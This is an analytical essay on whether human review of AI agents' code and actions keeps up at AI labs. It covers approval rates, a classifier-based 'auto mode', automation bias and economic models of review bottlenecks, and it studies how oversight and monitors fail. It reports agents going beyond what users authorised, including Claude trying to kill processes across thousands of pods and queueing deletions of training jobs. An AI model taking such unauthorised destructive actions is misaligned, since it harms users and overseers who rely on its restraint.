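If reviewers can't keep up, finished software should grow more slowly than code. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, found this pattern among more than 100,000 GitHub developers. They combined public activity with Microsoft's private data on who used which tool, and matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from one year earlier, which reduces the risk that the comparison group was using the same tools undetected. The effects below are for weeks 21 to 30 after adoption.

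| Output | Autocomplete, which suggests code as the developer types | Agents working alongside the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +228% | +741% |
| Commits | +36% | +109% |
| Pull requests opened | +11% | +65% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% |

Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinking gains to the human work that remains at each stage, including review. They fitted a model of software production to the autocomplete results and estimated an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between code from the previous stage and the effort that turns it into the next stage's output. With an elasticity that low, extra code adds little unless the effort grows too. But the model assumes that this effort limits output, so the estimate can't confirm that review is the cause.

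The table suggests that formal review explains only a small part of the rise in lines of code per release, which was about sevenfold (8.41 ÷ 1.20). Most of that rise happened before anyone opened a pull request, because lines per pull request rose about fivefold. The remaining factor of about 1.4 arose between opening a pull request and publishing a release, a period that includes testing, revising and deciding when to publish as well as review. The study counted pull requests opened and did not measure review.

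People may still be checking code earlier in the process. A developer working with an agent reads some of its output as it appears, and may discard much of it. Developers may also hold back changes they expect no colleague will have time to review. Neither would be counted as code review, though both reflect limits on human attention.

The gap has many other possible explanations. Agents write wordier code, which inflates the line count. Demirer and colleagues reply that wordiness can't inflate the number of commits or releases, and that the same pattern appears with autocomplete, even though developers accept each suggestion themselves. That seems right, but release counts can miss extra output, because a project that publishes once a month may keep to that schedule and put twice as much in each version. The release estimate also covers only developers who had published something in the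 weeks before adoption, a much smaller group than the other rows cover. The change in releases also varies by tool, from a 29% rise for Claude Code to roughly none for OpenAI's Codex.

Some of the extra code may also be software that few people want, which faster review would not change. The number of new apps on Apple's App Store rose from between 30,000 and 50,000 a month to about 100,000 by April 2026, but the total use of new apps in their first three months did not grow.

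The pressure on reviewers could well increase as agents work more independently. In the same study, agents that work unattended increased developers' commits by 34% but their pull requests by 72%. These agents add pull requests directly to the review queue, whereas autocomplete left people to decide what to submit.

### How organisations respond

Anthropic's experience is more relevant to AI research, though the company gives less detail. It reports that human code review has already become "a new bottleneck" as staff push more code around the organisation. It doesn't publish waiting times or backlog sizes, so it's unclear whether the bottleneck is a minor inconvenience or slows work seriously.

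As part of its response, Anthropic now has an automated version of Claude check each proposed change for bugs and security flaws before it can merge. Anthropic tested the reviewer on past code and found that it would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai, its chatbot's website.

This is a good result, because skilled engineers had already missed these bugs. For the same reason, it only shows what an AI reviewer adds to human review, and can't show what would happen if the AI replaced the people. Suppose a codebase has 100 serious bugs and human reviewers catch 60. An AI reviewer that catches a third of the other 40 brings the total to about 73. If people then stop reviewing, the total depends on how many of the original 60 the AI would find, which Anthropic's test didn't measure. Anthropic also doesn't give the number of false alarms, and people soon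 learn to ignore a reviewer that raises too many.

The test also covers a website, where a bad bug tends to be noticed. A bug in research code may never cause an incident. For example, the script that drops unrated problems would produce a slightly worse model and a wrong belief about the order of training data.

Anthropic may be moving beyond adding a second reader. In July 2026 Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, posted a scale of AI adoption on social media and placed the company "on step 3 and pushing toward 4". As Bodkin and colleagues summarise it, step 3 combines automatic reviews with controls on the agents' inputs, and people handle only the exceptions. At step 4, hundreds or thousands of agents run at once, and Claude starts most of them. The post doesn't show what every team does, and some parts of the company probably review code much more closely. Google, by contrast, still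 says that engineers approve its AI-generated code, which makes up 75% of its new code. That description doesn't specify how much of the code they read.

Managing by exception, in which software approves the low-risk changes, can catch more mistakes than having people read everything, provided they use the saved time to review the remaining changes more carefully. For example, if 200 of 10,000 changes contain a serious mistake, reviewers who skim all of them and catch 40% of the mistakes will find 80. If software approves 7,000 changes, reviewers have more time for each of the other 3,000 and might catch 60% of the mistakes there. They would then find 108 mistakes if the software had approved 20 of the bad changes, but only 60 if it had approved 100. The break-even point is about 67, so under these assumptions managing by exception catches more mistakes as long as the software approves fewer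 than a third of the bad changes.

That may be a reasonable risk for corrections to documentation, but less so for research code, where a small edit can do a lot of damage. Any rule that treats short changes as safe would approve the line that drops the unrated problems. A company could find out how well its own software performs by having people read a random sample of the automatically approved changes, which takes much less work than reading everything.

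Another option is to limit how many changes arrive. Open-source projects have the most obvious reason to do this, since strangers can send them code. Some have reported a rise in low-quality, AI-driven submissions that take up their core developers' time, according to Scientific American. A project can restrict who may submit, or cap the number of pull requests that one person or agent may have open. But caps that count changes rather than lines give people a reason to pack more into each change, and changes are already much longer than they were in 2024. Bodkin and colleagues would instead base the limit on how well a team understands its code, using audits that halt work on code the team can't explain.

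Any limit on submissions also reduces the speed that a lab bought the agents for. An AI reviewer or automatic approval preserves that speed, which is probably why labs will prefer them.

### What researchers say about reading code

A few lab employees have described how much their own habits have changed, but no survey shows how common their experience is. Daniel Selsam, who has worked at OpenAI for almost five years, wrote in *Personal Statement on AI Risk* (2026) that researchers are losing both the ability and the will to take real ownership of work that models drive. "I myself barely look at raw code anymore," he added, in a passage that Bodkin and colleagues quote. Selsam was arguing that AI has become dangerous, so he had a reason to choose a striking example, though this one is an unflattering account of his own conduct.

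Bodkin and colleagues also quote, without linking to the post, an OpenAI researcher who posts as roon. Roon says staff have little choice but to have one copy of the company's Astra model read what another has produced. According to roon, this change is recent, and "even 1-1.5 generations ago people were reading the code". An Anthropic employee described days when everything breaks and "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore".

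These remarks are compatible with some human review of code at the labs. Anthropic has a human review bottleneck, so people there must still be reviewing code. A researcher may also ignore the code of a throwaway experiment but read every line of a change to the main training system, which would be a sensible use of time.

The habit may be hard to reverse, though. Bodkin and colleagues cite randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin (2026), in which developers who used AI while learning a new programming library ended up worse at reading code and finding bugs than those who learned without AI. Experienced researchers already have those skills and may keep them for years. New staff who delegate to agents from the start may never develop them, and they will be reviewing the code later.

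Researchers who stop reading code can still check what it does. They can look at the graphs, rerun an experiment, or ask an agent to explain a surprising number. These checks work well when the result looks wrong, but they are much less likely to reveal an error that leaves the final score looking about right, such as a training set that is missing a tenth of its problems.

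## Do people who approve AI actions catch mistakes?

Code review happens after an agent has written something, but many coding agents also ask for permission while they work, for instance before deleting a folder or contacting an outside server. The agent shows the command and waits for a person to allow or refuse it. Requiring consent before an action is very strong human review in principle, but users of Claude Code approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

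Careful reviewers could also produce that figure. If one command in a thousand is dangerous, a perfect reviewer will approve 99.9% of all commands. Deliberately inserting errors and seeing whether reviewers catch them is a better test of whether they are checking.

### The 1,053-tester study

Anthropic ran such a test through a research vendor, with 1,053 paid professional testers. They worked in an environment built for the study, and they knew that someone was evaluating them but not what for. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. (Only the text changed, so nothing dangerous ever ran.)

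Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused. Anthropic's classifier, an AI check that decides whether an action may go ahead, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also gives the number that each caught and the other missed, which is enough to fill in the whole picture:

| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
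| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

A tester and the classifier together would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the classifier alone. Testers refused 15% of the commands the classifier blocked, but only 5% of those it let through. They were therefore least useful where a second check was needed, perhaps because the commands that got past the classifier looked more innocent to testers too.

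Testers also did worse in longer sessions, refusing about 17% of dangerous commands early on and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Approval fatigue, the tendency to stop reading requests after a long run of them, could explain this decline. But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the decline compares different people, and those who got through 50 prompts may have clicked faster from the start. Fatigue also can't account for most of the misses, because even fresh testers approved about five dangerous commands in six.

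Anthropic published these results on 7 August 2026 to explain a change to Claude Code. From 14 August, new sessions on its individual and team plans ran in "auto mode" unless the user had chosen otherwise. In October, Anthropic announced the same default for most Claude apps on those plans. In auto mode, the classifier allows safe actions and blocks risky ones. When an action is blocked, Claude looks for another approach or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the user goes back to approving actions by hand.

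This is review by exception, and it quickly reduced the share of agents' actions that humans review. Anthropic's staff use auto mode by default too. In one long internal session, Claude tried to kill processes across roughly two thousand pods (small groups of running programs) and queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs on hundreds of GPUs. The classifier flagged the commands before they ran.

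### How much weight the result can bear

The testers had little reason to care, because the code wasn't theirs and a mistake wouldn't have hurt them. A researcher who might lose a week's results would presumably read more carefully. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the answer, because auto mode lets agents run for longer without interruption. Willison (2026), a software developer, accepts that constant prompts don't keep people safe, but pointed out that the classifier still missed 11% of the commands and asked for more independent confirmation of its safety.

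An experiment that only counts dangerous commands also doesn't measure how often a check blocks safe ones, so a check that refused everything would score 100%. The classifier doesn't seem to have won by refusing too much. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that an earlier version blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by the company's staff.

In the same article, Anthropic reports that the classifier let through 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user authorised. With so few cases, the true rate could easily be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier flagged the danger but wrongly classed the action as having the user's consent. A user who asks Claude to "clean up" a pull request, for example, hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. Some of the 52 cases were included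 because an employee had refused the action, so people can catch such actions. Anthropic concedes that for someone who checks every action carefully, auto mode is "arguably a regression", and it still recommends human review of high-stakes changes to production systems.

Auto mode did much worse in an outside stress test, missing 115 of 142 actions (81%) that exceeded the user's permission, according to besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* The test deliberately put permitted and forbidden targets side by side, so this miss rate is a poor guide to ordinary use. The result does suggest that the classifier is much better at recognising dangerous commands than at working out what the user meant.

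Data from real use avoid the problem of artificial stakes. Anthropic looked at sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, and had a model grade the harm in each. Among sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. But people chose their own mode and may have been doing different work in each. The manual sessions also weren't fully manual. By June, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without asking, and many of these rules were broad enough to cover almost anything, so some of the harm probably came from commands that nobody saw. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about human attention, but better evidence about how well an approval system works once users have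 adjusted it.

Having something at stake may also help less than one would hope. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61% often approved at least one kind of agent action without looking closely. Developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice were more likely to do this than those who didn't (70% against 43%), and the gap remained after adjusting for how much they used agents. Developers on safety-critical systems also reported more approval without close review for six of the seven kinds of action in the survey. These are self-reports, and some kinds of action may not need close review. Still, the results give little support to the idea that the testers clicked "approve" only because the code wasn't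 theirs.

### Why people miss bad actions

Dangerous commands are rare, so reading every prompt carefully takes a lot of time for each one caught. Suppose a developer sees 100 prompts a day and one in 1,000 is dangerous. A dangerous one will then appear every ten working days on average, and spending 20 seconds on each prompt would take more than five and a half hours per dangerous command. Few people will keep that up, and it is often reasonable for them to assume they can undo the other commands.

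People catch a larger share of bad actions when those actions are common. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven went beyond the task, such as buying travel insurance or reading private messages. Participants who reviewed every action by hand blocked 59.6% of the overreach, more than four times the testers' rate. How common the bad actions were probably doesn't explain the whole difference, because Yan's participants also had plain-language descriptions and a short session.

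People review less carefully as requests multiply. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats a reviewer's attention as a limited resource. Someone who would read five requests a day will keep clicking "approve" when there are five hundred. Many users respond by turning the prompts off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of incidents involving agents and files. User review contributed to 105 of the incidents. In 80 of those 105, the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt gave too little information for a proper decision. A request to run "python3 setup.py", for example, looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever is in the script, which the prompt doesn't show.

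Past success also lowers people's guard. Psychologists use the term automation bias for the tendency to defer to a machine's recommendation instead of looking for independent evidence. In interviews for *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), one regular AI user said, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." This is a sensible enough way to save effort, but it leaves users less prepared for the next mistake as an agent improves.

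Dissanayake and colleagues tested 36 people on Python tasks with a coding agent. In some tasks, the agent's code contained a silent defect, one that passed the automatic checks. Participants knew that these checks covered only basic functionality, but they fixed just 28 of 71 silent defects. In 34 of the 43 misses, they rated their confidence that the solution was right at 4 or 5 out of 5. Reviewers' stated confidence is therefore a poor way to decide which reviews to repeat.

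Participants seemed more alert after a visible failure, but only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came right after a task in which the checks had failed, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. These numbers are small. Some tasks were also much harder than others, but the difference remained after adjusting for difficulty.

### Losing the skill to check

Paying attention doesn't help a reviewer who can't recognise the problem. In the same experiment, beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. Programming skill did help, and people mostly learn it by programming.

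According to Dissanayake and colleagues, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that automating routine work turns people into supervisors while taking away the experience they need to step in when the machine fails. People still have to handle the hard cases, but they no longer get practice from the easy ones because the machine does those.

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested one part of this argument. They gave 52 developers two short tasks with an unfamiliar programming library, and gave a random half of the developers an AI assistant that could write the full solution on request. Everyone then took a 27-point quiz without AI. The group that had used the assistant scored 4.15 points lower, with the largest gap on debugging questions, and hadn't finished the tasks significantly faster. A likely reason for the lower scores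 is that developers without AI ran into more errors and had to resolve them alone.

Quiz scores varied widely with how people used the assistant. Four participants who only had it write the code averaged 39%. Two others had it write the code and then asked questions until they understood the result, and they averaged 86%. These groups are tiny, and participants chose their own approach, so the difference may just reflect more curious people learning more. Still, the results suggest that people can have an AI write their code and still understand it if they take the time to do so.

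The experiment shows that people failed to gain a skill during an hour or so with an unfamiliar tool, but not that experts lose skills they already have. At AI labs, the evidence for such loss is mostly self-reported. Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers, interviewed 53 of them, and described a "paradox of supervision", in which using Claude well requires supervision, and supervision requires the coding skills that people may lose by relying on Claude. One employee worried less about being unable to do the work than about being unable to oversee it. A security engineer recalled a solution from Claude that was "really smart in the dangerous way", the kind only an experienced person would recognise as a problem.

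Other employees disagreed. One admitted to losing skills but thought they would come back if needed. Another rejected the worry about getting rusty because it assumes that coding will someday go back to how it was. That argument is fair for writing code but less convincing for checking it, which people still have to do. Some engineers occasionally solve a problem without Claude to stay sharp. The responses weren't anonymous, and people with strong opinions may have been more likely to answer, so we can't tell from the study how common these views are. The study also dates from August 2025, when more than half of respondents said they could "fully delegate" at most a fifth of their work.

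### What makes people catch more

Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 finding by Mosier and colleagues that people who feel accountable for a decision check more and show less automation bias. This is the best reason to expect a lab's researchers to do better than the paid testers. Bodkin and colleagues expect their proposed audits to have the same effect, since researchers would have to explain their work to independent auditors without AI help.

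Feedback may work in a similar way. Halfway through their experiment, Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants how their first three solutions had performed. The share of silent defects they fixed then rose from 28% to 51%, although practice could explain part of the gain.

Better information has the clearest effect on whether people catch mistakes. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) asked 80 volunteers to approve or refuse an agent's requests, half of which broke the user's instructions. Each volunteer used one of four displays.

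| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Those details, the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the action's consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

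Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. Organising the facts better may have helped further, but the estimate is uncertain and is consistent with no effect. Reviewers with the best display took twice as long as those with the simplest one, which over 100 prompts a day means 55 minutes instead of 27. It is unclear how much of the gain would remain if one request in a thousand were unsafe instead of one in two.

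In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) redesigned the record of an agent's steps to make it clearer, then tested it with 12 people. Participants found errors faster with the new design, but their overall accuracy hardly changed, and when they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent had been right. Across the project's studies, people often accepted a wrong answer because the agent's process looked reasonable.

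Showing people fewer prompts has helped less than the fatigue argument implies. Yan had an AI model screen the 18 actions for one group, which left ten for people to decide, including all seven cases of overreach. This group blocked 53.9% of the overreach, no more than the people who saw everything. Eighteen prompts may be too few to tire anyone, in which case the experiment is weak evidence about cutting five hundred prompts to five. Some participants may also have liked the extra help. Most of them let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, for example, although nobody had asked it to.

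Yan's third group wrote rules in advance and blocked about 20 percentage points less overreach than the group that reviewed every action by hand. People in the third group mostly chose rules that required the assistant to ask first, and when it asked, they approved two thirds of the overreach.

AI critiques have a mixed record too. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), people judged whether statements were true, with various kinds of AI help. When the AI was wrong, seeing its verdict and reasoning made people less accurate than having no help. Seeing only the evidence it had found did not have this effect. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024), an experiment with 29 developers, those who started from an AI-written review found no more of the serious problems than those who worked alone, and they mostly looked at the places the review had pointed to. Today's models would write much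 better reviews, but even a good critique can draw people's attention away from problems it doesn't mention.

### From commands to experiments and training runs

People seem to treat an experiment or a training run differently from a single command, which takes seconds to approve and looks much like the one before it. Claude Code sometimes presents a whole plan for approval before starting work, and users reject 39% of those plans, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. A rejected plan isn't necessarily a caught mistake, since the user may just prefer another approach. But the difference shows that people who approve commands with little scrutiny don't approve everything that way.

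In another respect experiments are harder to review, because the flaw may not appear in the report, whereas the dangerous commands in Anthropic's study were in the prompt for anyone who read it. In the easy-problems-first experiment, suppose the agent gathers its easy problems from several folders, one of which holds the problems set aside for the final test. A few hours later it trains on the combined file, and the score goes up. A person could approve every action, read an accurate report of the score, and still not know that the model had trained on the test problems. Hossain and colleagues found that even their best display didn't help reviewers catch violations that depended on a link across several steps. Reviewers approved 7 of 30 such requests with that display and 7 of 30 with the plain log.

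For reviewing experiments, the 39% of silent defects that Dissanayake's participants fixed is therefore a closer guide than the testers' 13.6%, though short Python functions are still a long way from research. A specialist who cares about the result should do better. One who has stopped reading code, or never learned to, could do worse. The classifier's 89% carries over least of all, because auto mode works from a list of recognisable harms, such as destroying data or sending it outside the company, and there is no comparable list for a misleading experiment. (Whether AI can judge research is a separate question.)

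Approving a large training run is even less like answering a permission prompt. There are so few runs to approve, and several people debate each one, so approval fatigue should hardly matter. Overconfidence, fading skills, or a persuasive summary from an agent could still lead reviewers to miss mistakes.

Experiment reports fall somewhere in between, depending partly on how many a lab has each researcher review. A researcher who receives one report a day can open the raw data and rerun the main comparison. If agents send the same researcher forty a day, approving them will become a lot like approving commands.

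## When does human review slow research, and when is it worth the cost?

Reviewers who open the raw data and rerun the main comparison catch more mistakes, but other people have to wait for them. The wait hardly mattered when the code took weeks to write, but an agent can now write it in an afternoon, so reviewing the work may take longer than doing it.

### Amdahl's law

Suppose a project takes 100 days, including 10 days of human review, and agents then do the other 90 days of work ten times faster. The project now takes 9 + 10 = 19 days, so it is only about 5.3 times faster. Engineers call the general rule Amdahl's law, after the computer scientist Gene Amdahl:

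speedup = 1 ÷ (h + (1 − h) ÷ s)

Here h is the share of the original time spent on review, and s is how many times faster everything else becomes. Even if everything else took no time, the speedup would be only 1 ÷ h, which is ten in this example. Making everything else a hundred times faster would give a speedup of 9.2.

The law also explains why the pressure to cut review grows as agents improve. Halving the review time would have shortened the original project by 5%, a saving few managers would pursue, but it would shorten the 19-day project by 26%.

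Anthropic applies Amdahl's law to its own organisation. Code review is one bottleneck, and staff working with capable models also now produce far more ideas and tools than the company can pursue. But the overall pace of research is a poor measure of how much review remains, because a lab could match the 1.9-fold acceleration that METR estimated at Anthropic even if half of its original work had not sped up at all.

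Human review can slow a lab less than Amdahl's law suggests, because the law assumes that review time is fixed and that all work stops until review is finished. Managers can shorten reviews, and agents can start a second project while the first one waits. The first project still finishes late, but the lab as a whole loses little as long as its reviewers can keep up with the number of projects.

### Reviewer capacity

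Suppose a team has 20 reviewer-hours a day and spends half an hour on each code change, so it can review 40 changes. Agents then raise the number of changes to 320 a day, the same eightfold rise as in the code that Anthropic's typical engineer merges. The team's choices follow from a simple identity:

coverage × time per change × number of changes = reviewer-hours

If reviewers still spend half an hour on each change they read, the share of changes they read falls to 12.5%. Reading every change would leave them less than four minutes for each. Spending half an hour on every change would take 160 reviewer-hours a day, the full-time work of 20 people.

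Reviewers with limited time can read a few changes closely or skim all of them. Which catches more mistakes depends on how quickly they find them. If half an hour of reading catches 60% of the mistakes in a change, reading one change in eight catches 7.5% of all mistakes. Skimming every change for four minutes could easily catch more of the mistakes on the surface, such as a password left in the code. But if it takes ten minutes to understand what a change is for, a reviewer who stops after four will miss nearly all the deeper mistakes. Research code probably has more of the deeper kind, so a lab would do better to read fewer changes closely, starting with the riskiest.

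Delays start to grow before the reviewers run out of hours, because changes arrive unevenly and some take longer to read. The simplest textbook model of a queue treats the whole team as one fast reviewer:

average turnaround in days = 1 ÷ (changes the team can review per day − changes that arrive per day)

If reviewers can handle 40 changes in an eight-hour day, the average turnaround is 48 minutes when 30 changes arrive per day, two hours when 36 arrive, and a full working day when 39 arrive. At 40 or more, the queue keeps growing. A lab that wants quick reviews therefore has to pay for reviewers who are sometimes idle, which a budget committee may see as waste.

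Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, treat this shortage of checking time as the main limit on what an economy full of AI agents can produce. They point out that someone who can judge one agent's output may not have enough time to judge the output of a hundred agents working at once. Better training wouldn't solve that problem.

### Can machine work make up for missing review?

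In the capacity model, nothing can replace a reviewer's time, but in a lab, extra machine work sometimes can. If agents repeat an experiment five times with different random starting points, a person may need less time to trust the result. Economists use the elasticity of substitution, σ, to measure how easily one input can replace another. When σ = 0, the two inputs work only in fixed proportions, like cars and drivers. A higher σ means that one can more easily replace the other.

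Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, builds a model of AI research on this idea:

Y = [α^(1/σ) × M^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−α)^(1/σ) × H^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

Y is research output. M is machine work, measured by how many researchers it would take to do it, and H is the number of human researchers. Machines can do a share α of research tasks, so people have to do the remaining 1 − α. Tadepalli's human-only tasks can be of any kind, but suppose here that they are all review.

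When σ is below one, the exponent on M is negative, so the machine term shrinks towards zero as M grows. Output then approaches a ceiling that depends only on people and on the share of tasks they keep:

maximum Y = H × (1−α)^(−1/(1−σ))

The table shows this for one human researcher when machines can do 90% of the tasks. Tadepalli considers only σ below one, but the formula extends to higher values.

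| Elasticity σ | Output with M = 10 | Output with M = 100 | Output with M = 1,000 | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 55 | 93 | 100 |
| 0.61 | 11 | 68 | 207 | 367 |
| 1 | 11 | 87 | 694 | None |
| 2 | 11 | 96 | 919 | None |

The first row gives the same limit of ten as Amdahl's law. At σ = 1, output has no ceiling, but it still falls to zero if nobody reviews anything. When σ is above 1, the lab can produce output without reviewers. At σ = 2, removing the human researcher would reduce output from 919 to 900.

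When each person has ten researchers' worth of machine work, the elasticity hardly matters, since output is 10 or 11 in every row. So a lab at that stage could easily see no sign of a review bottleneck and still hit one later.

Tadepalli's main estimate of σ is 0.61, with a range from 0 to 0.83. Over that range, the ceiling in this example rises from 10 to more than 750,000. Knowing that a ceiling exists is therefore not much use without a good estimate of σ, and nobody seems to have one for review. σ probably also varies between kinds of review. If a rule requires a person to approve every large training run, σ is zero for that step because extra agents can't substitute for the person's approval.

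The ceiling also rises as machines take over more tasks. At σ = 0.5, automating 99% of tasks instead of 90% raises it from 100 to 10,000. Tadepalli estimates that each doubling in the length of task AI can complete automates about 60% of the work that still needs people. In simulations of whether AI progress could keep accelerating without more researchers or chips, the remaining human tasks were the only obstacle in 7% of cases, while slow growth in the work agents get out of each chip was the only obstacle in 37%.

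These simulations may understate how much review could slow research, because people in the model keep only the tasks that AI can't do, whereas in practice they may keep reviewing work after AI could do the review itself. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes research that AI could do from research that AI actually does, since regulation or slow adoption may keep people involved. If a lab or a government required human review for 1% of tasks, better models would not shrink that share. Output could still grow 100-fold before reaching the ceiling if σ were near zero, and much further at higher values of σ.

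Catalini and colleagues assume an elasticity of substitution of one between human checking and machine work, mainly because it keeps the mathematics simple. This is hard to reconcile with their claim that output is "strictly capped" by people's capacity to check it, since an elasticity of one implies no cap. If machine work had a weight of 0.9, a thousandfold increase in checked machine work would raise the effective supply of labour about 500-fold with no extra human capacity. Another part of their model sets a stronger limit, because only the share of agents' work that people can afford to check counts as productive. Output could stagnate if that share fell as fast as the number of agents rose.

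### How better agents change the value of people

Hours of review are a poor measure if the quality of each step matters. Alex Imas's *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* gives the example of a drummer, for whom being mostly on the beat isn't good enough. In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer modelled this kind of work, which economists call O-ring production after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger.

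Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, apply the idea to jobs that machines partly take over. The qualities of the tasks multiply, so one badly done task lowers the value of all the others. Suppose a project has ten steps, each with a 95% chance of being right. The whole project is then right 60% of the time. If machines raise nine of the steps to 99%, the project is right 87% of the time. The remaining human step also becomes more valuable, because improving it by one percentage point now adds 0.91 points to the project's chance of success, up from 0.63.

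People can also spend more time on the tasks that remain. If someone splits 40 hours evenly across ten tasks and machines take over nine, all 40 hours can go to the last one. Even if the number of projects then rises eightfold, that person has five hours for the task on each project, up from four. Gans and Goldfarb find that this extra time per task can raise workers' income under partial automation, because machines make the remaining bottleneck tasks more valuable.

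This is encouraging for people who choose research questions, but it doesn't apply to people who inspect finished work. An inspector's job is to catch mistakes made by other people and agents. If 20% of results are wrong and a reviewer catches half of them, review catches ten wrong results in every hundred. If better agents bring the error rate down to 5%, the same reviewer catches two or three. Better agents therefore raise the value of a person's own contribution but lower the value of checking each item, unless mistakes become more harmful or more numerous in total.

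A human check's position in the workflow also affects whether it remains. In *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026) model production as a sequence of steps in which neighbouring AI steps can join into a fully automated chain. They find that AI steps cluster, and that a step is more likely to be given to AI if a neighbouring step already has been.

Human checks between steps slow research because the agent must wait for a reviewer. Suppose an agent designs, builds, runs and analyses an experiment in four one-hour steps, and each check takes two hours because the reviewer is usually busy with something else. The experiment takes 12 hours with a check after every step, but six with only a final check. The lab will be tempted to keep only the final check, though a flaw in the design may not show in the final report.

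Labs can also avoid waiting for people by choosing research that needs little human checking. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results are easy to verify, such as making code run faster, and less with new model designs. They show why this may speed up progress only temporarily. Suppose half the computing cost of a model comes from code that agents can improve and half from a design that they can't. Making the first half a hundred times cheaper cuts the total by only about half, and further savings then have to come mostly from the design, which people have to judge.

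### Computing power as a rival bottleneck

Human review slows a lab only if nothing else is slowing it more. The most likely larger constraint is computing power. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments and only 10% to final training runs. Experiments now have to share chips with AI agents. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months.

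Suppose a lab's agents propose 100 large experiments a day, its reviewers can check 20, and its cluster can run 10. The cluster is the bottleneck. Sending one experiment back for another look barely slows research, because another approved experiment takes its place. Reviewers can also pick the best 10. If the lab then triples its computing power, the cluster can run 30 experiments, but reviewers can still check only 20. The lab has to leave a third of the cluster idle or run 10 experiments that nobody has checked.

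How often labs are in the first position depends on whether more thinking can make up for fewer experiments. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure this with data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They used the same kind of production function, but with research computing power and research labour as the two inputs. They looked at how much more computing power each lab used per employee as it became cheaper relative to wages. A large increase suggests that the two inputs can replace each other.

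Whitfill and Wu's first estimate of the elasticity was 2.58, which would mean that clever researchers could get by with less computing. Their second estimate accounted for experiments near the scale of the best models becoming more expensive as those models grow. It was −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero and would mean that extra thinking is useless without more experiments. The two results imply quite different futures for labs, and Whitfill and Wu don't claim to know which is right.

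The data include only 27 observations, each covering one lab in one year. The first result also looks less secure than the second, because it fell from 2.58 to 0.89, just below the dividing line of one, when Whitfill and Wu calculated computing prices another way. They also had to assume that every lab's research computing equalled a third of its training computing in every year. That is hard to reconcile with the 90% estimate for OpenAI, though the two may define research differently. The assumption could distort both results if the true ratio changed over time, but a constant error would not. Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive, and *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) also describes the evidence on computing bottlenecks as mixed.

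These models conflict most directly over whether AI can replace people at all.

| Model | What AI can replace | What can hold research back |
|---|---|---|
| Whitfill and Wu | Human researchers, completely | Computing power for experiments |
| Tadepalli | A growing share of tasks, but never all | Human-only tasks, or too little work from each chip |
| Catalini and colleagues | Work that people can measure | People's capacity to check the rest |

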